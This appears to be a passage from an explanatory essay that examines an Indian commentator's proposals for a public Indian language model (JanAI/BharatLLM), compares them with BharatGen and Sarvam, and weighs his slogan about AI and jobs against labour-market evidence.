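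A language model also chooses the ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the model infers what the user wants from several turns of a conversation and runs an auction for the placement. A conversation can reveal far more about a person than a search query.

ChatGPT's ad business is still small beside Google's. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even the higher figure is about 1.5 per cent of what Google Search earned in 2024. OpenAI promised before the launch that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and if it keeps that promise, part of what Bindra hoped for will still hold. But Google also kept its ads well apart from its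 search results at first.

### JanAI, the third way

By September 2023 Bindra was asking what India should do while American companies fought over search. In *What should India's AI model look like?*, Bindra and Tiwari (2023) described two existing approaches. Big Tech leads in the United States, while Chinese companies work with the government and build its controls on information into their models. Bindra and Tiwari argued that India should take a third path and offer generative AI as a digital public good, which they called JanAI ("jan" means people).

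Their precedent was India Stack, the country's shared digital systems for identity (Aadhaar), payments (UPI) and data exchange. The state made these available to everyone, and start-ups built services on top of them. A model or set of models called BharatLLM would become another layer. The government, the IT industry and technical institutions such as the IITs, India's elite engineering colleges, would build it together. They would train it on "the rich data that IndiaStack generates" and tune it for Indian languages and problems. Companies could then make specialised versions, start-ups could use it in their products alongside ChatGPT, and millions of individuals could use it for creative work.

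The plan gave India's IT industry a central role, and both men had a stake in that industry. Tiwari ran a digital engineering centre at Thoughtworks India, the consultancy that Bindra has advised.

They also expected India to build its own safeguards on privacy and bias, drawing on "collective and societal privacy and trust" where the West stresses the individual. Pratima H reports that Bindra told Dataquest that Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, hints at how differently Indians think about privacy, and that JanAI would be an ethics model as well as a delivery model. He did not name a rule that would follow from this. The collective approach also fits poorly with a 2017 ruling by India's Supreme Court, in a case that began as a challenge to Aadhaar. The court held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right grounded in individual dignity. Collective privacy could easily end up weaker,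 since the government that runs the model is also the body most likely to speak for the collective.

### What Altman said in Delhi

Bindra and Tiwari wrote that Sam Altman had "actively discouraged" India from making its own models, but this leaves out part of what he said. At an Economic Times event in New Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Altman whether India could build a tool like ChatGPT. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (large general-purpose models that others adapt). He added that "it's your job to like try anyway", and that he believed both things. He later said he had been answering a question about competing with just $10 million, according to Dixit (2023), in *'Taken out of context'*.

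On the same visit, Altman said, "Some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", as Phartiyal (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*. JanAI is much closer to such an effort than to a start-up with $10 million.

Altman returned in February 2025 and said that "India should be a leader in this space", according to Vishwakarma. India had by then become OpenAI's second-largest market, so he had a commercial reason to speak well of it. Storyboard18 reports that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier.

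### Where the India Stack comparison breaks down

The training data is the weakest part of the plan. An Aadhaar record holds a name, a date of birth, an address and biometrics such as fingerprints. A UPI record shows who paid whom, how much and when. A language model learns from running text, but a billion such records contain hardly any sentences in Tamil or Odia. They could help other software, such as a system that spots fraud. Language models also sometimes memorise and repeat pieces of their training data, so a model trained on UPI records could reveal people's payments.

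Some of this use would also be illegal. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 forbids using core biometric data for anything except issuing Aadhaar numbers and confirming identity. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed a month before the article appeared, generally allows personal data to be used only with consent or for listed purposes. But it lets the government exempt its own agencies, so the government might find a way to use payment data, though it would gain very little text.

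Bindra and Tiwari did not say who would pay for the computing, and their comparison with clean air and defence hides the problem. McCarthy and Agarwal explain in *AI as a Public Good* that economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A model's parameter file can meet that definition because anyone can copy it, but answering questions with the model cannot, since a chip working on one person's question isn't free for another's.

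If each answer cost a tenth of a rupee, a figure used only for illustration, and each of 1.4 billion Indians asked one question a day, the bill would come to about ₹5,100 crore a year (a crore is ten million). That is half the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's multi-year AI programme. This cost recurs with every answer and comes on top of training, which Kshirsagar puts at between $100 million and $1 billion for a frontier model.

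An early lead also tends to last longer for a payments network like UPI than for a language model, because the network becomes more useful as more people and shops join it. A language model gains much less from having more users, and a better one may come out within months. The parts of a national AI programme most like UPI are therefore its collections of text and recorded speech, which later models can reuse.

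### Should the public pay for it?

The nonprofit Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* argues against spending taxpayers' money on training a cutting-edge model from scratch. It argues that such training is a gamble, that newer models turn old ones into "also-rans" within months, and that a developing country has surer uses for the money. It recommends that the government publish datasets and supply computing power, while private firms take the risk of building foundation models and other developers adapt open models, which anyone can download.

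Some of what Bindra wanted doesn't require an Indian model. *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, by Rathi and Banerjee, describes Jugalbandi, a service that connects models like ChatGPT to Bhashini, the government's translation service, so that people can ask about laws and public services in their own language.

Bindra and Tiwari blurred this choice by writing of both "training" and "fine-tuning" BharatLLM. Fine-tuning an existing model costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model from scratch. If they meant fine-tuning, they and the foundation mostly agree.

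The best reply to the foundation is about language. By the foundation's own figures, Indian languages make up 25 per cent of one Indian model's training data and 0.01 per cent of the training data for Meta's Llama. These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, since 0.01 per cent of ten trillion tokens is still a billion, but those tokens are divided among India's 22 scheduled languages, some of which have little text online. Ravindran argues in *AI models for India* that AI systems need language-specific rules to understand sentences in Tamil or Hindi properly. Translating every question into English and every answer back also adds two steps where errors can occur.

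The other reply is that India would depend on foreign suppliers. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw its service, and its government can order it to. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, recommends combining partnerships, open-source work and gradual capability building to reduce that risk. A downloaded open model removes much of the risk because its maker can't switch off the copy, though nobody can be sure the next version will be open too. An Indian model doesn't remove it entirely. BharatGen, the public programme closest to BharatLLM, works with the American chipmaker Nvidia on training.

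Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, argues that sovereignty should mean finding appropriate solutions to real problems, and that governments are wrong to measure success by counting start-ups or funds raised. By that test, speech recognition that works for a farmer who can't read is worth more than a large model that brings India prestige. These arguments make it easy to defend spending public money on language data, speech and modest models, but not on a race to match OpenAI.

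### What India built

The government launched BharatGen in September 2024. The Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* describes a consortium led by IIT Bombay that would deliver generative AI "as a public good", using Indian data and open-source software, and quotes a minister comparing it to UPI. Its first widely available text model, Param 1, has 2.9 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as GPT-3. According to Shinde (2025), in *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*, the IndiaAI Mission awarded the consortium over ₹900 crore (roughly $100 million) a year after the launch, most of it for chips, and the consortium's lead scientist was aiming for a trillion parameters. For language data, which Aadhaar does not provide, its staff visited publishers and local radio stations.

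The mission also chose private companies. It promised Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Ministers praised the company at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government paper from that week, lists models that speak 11 Indian languages, transcribe 22 and read handwritten documents. The paper is promotional, takes some figures from Sarvam's website and does not compare the models with foreign ones.

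| | JanAI proposal | BharatGen | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Government, IT industry and IITs | Consortium led by IIT Bombay | Private company with state support |
| Training material | India Stack data, tuned for Indian languages | Indian text and speech, including from publishers and radio | Indian languages and local data |
| Public support | Not specified | Over ₹900 crore | ₹246.72 crore in money and computing |
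| Access | Public service, open to firms | Open-source public good | Commercial products and government services |

Sarvam's most interesting project is with the authority that runs Aadhaar. Sarvam's software will run on the authority's own computers, where it will answer people by voice and flag possible fraud. Bindra and Tiwari wanted to feed India Stack's data to a model, but running the model where the data is already held is a better way to get some of the same benefits.

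Bindra restated his proposal in March 2025 in *India must build its own LLMs and apps*. He added chips, data centres and basic research to the list of things India needed, and no longer mentioned training on India Stack's data. He was encouraged by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had made AI look much cheaper to build. But DeepSeek also weakens the case for India making its own models, because India can download DeepSeek's for free and adapt them.

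BharatGen looks much like BharatLLM, even in name, but there is no evidence that Bindra influenced it. The ideas were already in circulation. In *The real AIpocalypse*, Bhagat (2023) called for Indian language models six months before Bindra and Tiwari did, and in May 2023 Business Standard published a call for public datasets and AI as a public good. India Stack was also an obvious template for any Indian official. Bindra's documented work for the government is the AI literacy course. In May 2026, two years after the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, he was still asking it to treat AI as a national mission, according to Ranjan and Bindra.

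## What he told firms and workers to do

Bindra gave his advice to managers in pieces, at the Mint summit in June 2023, in his October keynote and in his December interview. In the order a manager would need them, the pieces make a six-step procedure:

1. Use older AI to predict, forecast and classify, and generative AI to create text, images and ideas.
2. Combine the two, because Bindra expected business software to contain both.
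3. Look for value in tools made for one industry. General-purpose tools ("the horizontals") are interesting, but "the verticals will be useful", as Lahiri reports him saying.
4. Make AI the chief executive's concern and not only the technology chief's.
5. Have a person who knows the subject check the output.
6. Treat ethics, privacy and transparency as part of adoption, and decide who is accountable for what the AI writes.

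This advice is sensible and fairly general. The distinction between classifying and creating has since blurred, because a language model can now also sort complaints by topic or flag an angry email. Indian firms may find ethics the easiest step to skip. Bindra told Carnegie India in 2026 that in the surveys where Indians rank among the most optimistic about AI, they are also the least concerned about its ethics.

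### A campaign draft from prompt to check

Bindra told Gaule that communications staff should let the AI produce basic content and ideas, then have a person apply "the appropriate lenses" for the client. He didn't give a worked example, so the one that follows is invented.

A hospital chain in Pune wants people over 40 to come in for a diabetes test. An older kind of AI, trained on past appointments, ranks patients by how likely they are to respond to an invitation. The communications officer then writes a chatbot prompt with the audience, price, dates and clinics, asks for 120 words in English and Marathi, and tells the model not to add any medical facts. The officer leaves patients' names and test results out of the prompt.

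The chatbot returns three drafts in under a minute. The best one is warm and clear, and invites people to drop in any time, even after lunch. But this hospital uses a fasting blood sugar test, so a patient who has just eaten will get a misleading result. A nurse would spot the mistake immediately, but an agency copywriter may well miss it because nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

In another draft, the officer can't find a source for the claim that one in three adults in Pune has diabetes, and deletes it. A Marathi speaker checks the translation. The officer also searches for phrases taken from other people's work, because Bindra had warned that the output is an amalgam of what is already on the web. Then a named person signs off the final version.

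In this example, checking still costs money even though drafting is now nearly free. A firm that budgets only for the chatbot will probably skip the check that would catch the mistake about lunch.

### Four kinds of job and one slogan

In the keynote, Bindra looked at jobs through four "lenses". He said generative AI would take some jobs, mainly routine ones, and leave others alone, especially those that need empathy or creativity. It would also create new jobs and improve most of the rest by removing their dull parts.

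This scheme gives no numbers, so almost any outcome fits it. Its one fairly specific claim was that creativity protects a job. But about fourteen months later, in December 2024, Bindra listed "creative functions" among those in the "immediate cross-hairs" of generative AI, together with contact centres, software development and marketing.

There is some evidence of both lost and created work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research it cites found that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent, though writers can't easily switch to that work. The Carnegie Endowment notes that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. That is encouraging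 about the long run, but the change took longer than a person's career.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Bindra told workers at the June summit to "recalibrate" and treat AI as a "powerful tool", because someone using it could replace them. By December he was telling Gaule that a person using generative AI was "very likely to" take a worker's job.

He was repeating a popular idea. The economist Richard Baldwin said nearly the same thing at a World Economic Forum summit in May 2023, and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School made it the title of a Harvard Business Review interview that August. Rohit Tandon of the consultancy Deloitte made a similar point to Indian readers in DT Next's *AI won't snatch jobs, will create new roles* (2024).

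The slogan pictures one job and two rivals for it. That picture holds only if a worker with AI doesn't do the work of several people. The arithmetic is simple:

workers needed = work to be done ÷ work each person can do

If ten copywriters each become 50 per cent more productive, their old work needs only 6.7 people. All ten are still needed if cheaper copy leads clients to order 50 per cent more of it, but if orders stay the same, three are surplus, however well all ten use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes the same choice for banks, which can shrink their junior teams or keep them and do more.

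Bindra knew that firms might choose to shrink their workforces. In the interview where he gave Gaule the slogan, he also said the tools could reduce manpower costs. A guest on the World Bank's podcast *Will AI make or take the next billion jobs* (2026) described doing this in customer support. Instead of hiring and teaching a few people, as before, the guest would now rather hire one consultant who brings AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), at "a fraction" of the old cost.

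The slogan also holds only if AI continues to require a human worker. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service staff with AI agents in 2024 and later had to rehire people because quality fell, according to Outlook Business' *The Inference*. This supports Bindra, although it is one company and the agents have improved since.

### Fewer junior hires, much the same pay

The strongest evidence of harm comes from American payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford compared employment across occupations more and less exposed to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after generative AI spread. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations was stable or still growing. The decline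 is measured against a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 13 per cent of the young workers lost their jobs. The researchers also controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a few companies having a bad year can't explain the result.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that the decline was steepest where AI automates work instead of assisting the worker. It also describes a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who used job postings to identify firms adopting AI. From 2023 those firms cut early-career hiring by 22 per cent.

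If firms simply stopped advertising junior posts, then nobody took those jobs, with or without AI. The slogan has no place for this.

Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before the chatbot's release, and American interest rates had started rising in March 2022, eight months before it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites one study in which the apparent effect is much weaker in some settings after accounting for remote work, and another that finds no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. It also cites contrary evidence from a study of 110 economies, in which online job postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to those for less exposed ones after ChatGPT.

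The age pattern doesn't settle the argument, because an ordinary hiring slump also tends to hit newcomers first. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

A Danish study comes closer to testing the slogan directly, because its researchers could see who was using AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, then linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time.

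Up to 2024, Danes who used AI had gained no visible advantage over colleagues who didn't. However, the study covers chatbots and offers little evidence about the agents that came later. It is also compatible with the American result, since a firm can make no changes to its existing staff and still hire fewer graduates.

Trials on single tasks find much bigger gains than 3 per cent. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) collects several such trials. In customer support, an AI assistant raised novices' resolution rate by 35 per cent but did not help the top performers. Programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished their tasks 56 per cent faster.

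Chen and Meng explain the support result with a model in which the AI adds the same amount to everyone's work:

output = what the worker's own skill produces + what the AI's draft adds

If an expert produces 10 units and a novice 5, and AI adds 5 to each, the expert goes from producing twice as much as the novice to one and a half times as much (15 to 10). Both get the same draft, and the expert is better only at editing it. On this model, using AI is an advantage only until everyone uses the same chatbot, but knowing the subject still helps after that. This supports Bindra's rule about the expert checker more than it supports his slogan.

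The model applies only to tasks the AI can do. Chen and Meng cite an experiment in which consultants who trusted the AI beyond its competence did worse.

AI helps novices most, yet firms are hiring fewer of them. A firm can use AI to give novices harder work, or it can have experienced staff give the easy work to AI. If the payroll result reflects AI, many American firms have been doing the latter. They may regret it, because Bindra's procedure needs people who can check drafts, and juniors learn to do that by first doing the work themselves.

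The slogan doesn't mention employers, who make this choice. In *Artificial intelligence does not destroy jobs—CEOs do*, published in Mint, Venkatesan (2025) complained that too many leaders were using AI "as a chainsaw to cut costs". INSEAD Knowledge reports that companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce cited AI for more than 50,000 American job cuts in 2025. A company may blame AI rather than admit that it over-hired, so this figure doesn't measure how many people AI replaced.

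Employers can also buy AI tools that make human expertise more valuable. Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro-worker* (2026) discusses a proposal for such tools by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. A manager could use Bindra's six steps equally well to improve staff or to cut jobs.

### India's IT services

In October 2023 Bindra pointed out the irony that generative AI could disrupt the technology industry itself. India has much at stake because its IT services companies employ huge numbers of graduates to write, test and maintain software for foreign clients.

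The largest of them, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), belongs to the group where Bindra began his career. Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) reports that TCS's headcount fell by 19,755, or 3.2 per cent, in the quarter to September 2025. This was its steepest drop ever, though the figure includes people who left voluntarily. Bloomberg blamed strained relations with the United States as well as AI.

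TCS, however, attributed its layoffs to skill mismatches and the difficulty of redeploying people, and explicitly denied that automation was the cause, according to BasisPoint Insight's *AI Tests India's Tech Model and Policy Vision*. The head of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital also thought that the true impact of AI had yet to come, according to The Morning Context's *Indian IT companies are rethinking the staffing pyramid ahead of AI disruption*.

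"Skill mismatch" sounds like Bindra's own view that people who don't adapt lose out to people who do. But if AI-literate recruits had taken those jobs one for one, headcount would have stayed the same. By May 2026, Bindra was saying that he hardly knew any good software engineer who didn't use AI tools, so using AI no longer distinguishes the people who keep their jobs in that occupation from the people who lose them.

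Indian employers disagree about what comes next. ThePrint's *AI and jobs* page for May 2026 contrasts Nithin Kamath of the stockbroker Zerodha, who promised no AI layoffs, with Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho, who suggested alternatives such as caregiving.

### The AI customer

Bindra applied the slogan to marketers in his Mint column of 6 December 2024. Two days earlier, he had posted that it was truer for them than for most because a new kind of customer was emerging. Marketers had already made one wrenching change, from serving the pre-internet "industrial" customer to serving the "digital" customer who knew Amazon and Google. Now they faced the "AI customer", whose expectations would differ again.

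Such a customer might use the software travel agent that Bindra described in a talk a few months later. According to Singh's *AI + human will be the new "Human"*, it would book the flight and hotel itself to suit the customer's tastes and budget. The customer may then never see the hotel's advertisement.

The first part of this forecast has begun to happen. The consultancy Bain warned in *Your Next Customer Will Find You Using AI. Now What?* (2026) that consumers increasingly discover products through AI, and that a brand missing from the AI's shortlist has already lost the sale. Since the models draw on reviews, press coverage and comparison sites, Bain advised firms to make sure those sources describe them accurately. Bain sells advice on such problems, but its account fits Bindra's forecast well.

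His warning about marketing jobs is harder to judge. In *Marketing in the age of AI*, Dominic (2025) replied to the general enthusiasm in the same newspaper, arguing that the consumer's mind was too complex for the AI agents of the time to understand in a useful way. Dominic had worked on a famous Indian toothpaste campaign. His objection is a reason to think AI won't replace the few people who devise such campaigns, but it doesn't apply to the larger number who write variations of banner ads.

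### AI literacy and the slogan after agents

From 2025, Bindra's main remedy was AI literacy, which his company teaches. Bindra and Magazine (2025) repeated the slogan in *How to build AI literacy and become a power user* and added that literacy separates the person who takes the job from the person who loses it.

Bindra compares AI literacy to knowing a language, since people who know a language don't need training to read each new novel. In May 2026, he gave Ranjan and Bindra's listeners the example of an AI-literate recruiter, who would automate part of the hiring process without going to the IT department.

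His "three laws" of AI literacy are that everyone needs to be literate although few need to be experts, that literacy now means using AI as well as reading, writing and arithmetic, and that spending on AI tools will fail if people lack it. He and Magazine teach it as a ladder of five steps:

| Step | What the learner does with AI |
|---|---|
| Reads | Takes in and summarises information |
| Writes | Creates text, video and other material |
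| Adds | Analyses |
| Thinks | Brainstorms, with AI as a "second brain" |
| Does | Has agents carry out tasks |

Employers asked for AI skills in nearly one in four American tech jobs posted in early 2025 (Rattner 2025, *How the AI talent race is reshaping the tech job market*). By July 2026, employers expected basic AI skills from all workers, and most would pay a premium for them (Hale 2026, *'That is the wrong model for the AI era'*).

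The evidence that literacy is what holds companies back is thinner. Bindra told Carnegie India that adoption inside firms was "still abysmally low" more than three years after ChatGPT, and he cited a study by MIT's NANDA project as showing that 95 per cent of generative AI start-ups don't scale. That 2025 study was about companies' own AI projects, not start-ups. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of some 300 public projects, and found that only about 5 per cent of the pilots it looked at had a measurable effect on profits. It mainly blamed tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to a firm's way of working, and it denied that talent was the core barrier, which is nearly the opposite of what Bindra used it to argue.

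AI literacy has another limit as a national policy. If two people compete for one job and the more literate one gets it, teaching both still leaves one of them without that job. Literacy helps everyone only if there are new jobs to move into. Bindra believes there will be, because computers eliminated stenographers in India and then gave rise to the IT industry. He may be right, but that is one precedent, and the IT industry is now in trouble itself.

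D'Monte (2025), in *How Will 'Agentic AI' Change Our Workplace?*, called the slogan an "oft-repeated maxim" and asked whether it would still apply if the "someone" using AI tools were an AI agent. The article's examples included Nugget, an Indian AI customer service agent that handled more than 15 million interactions a month for the food delivery company Zomato and its sister businesses.

Bindra had declared 2025 the year of AI agents and predicted "service as a software", in which AI would handle entire workflows. Even so, he repeated the slogan unchanged that July, four months after D'Monte's question.

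By May 2026 he was blunter about job losses. He told Carnegie India that AI would "destroy certain jobs" and create "massive new jobs", and that trying to protect the old ones was futile. He preferred the term "job transformation", and he repeated a line he had read from someone in Sweden about protecting workers instead of jobs. This position is better than the slogan because it admits that a job can disappear without anyone else getting it.

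He has changed the course more than the slogan. For their next book, he and Magazine are considering adding steps to the ladder, including "orchestrating", a skill he connects with agents. The slogan would still be literally true if one person directing ten agents replaced a whole team, because that person would be using AI.
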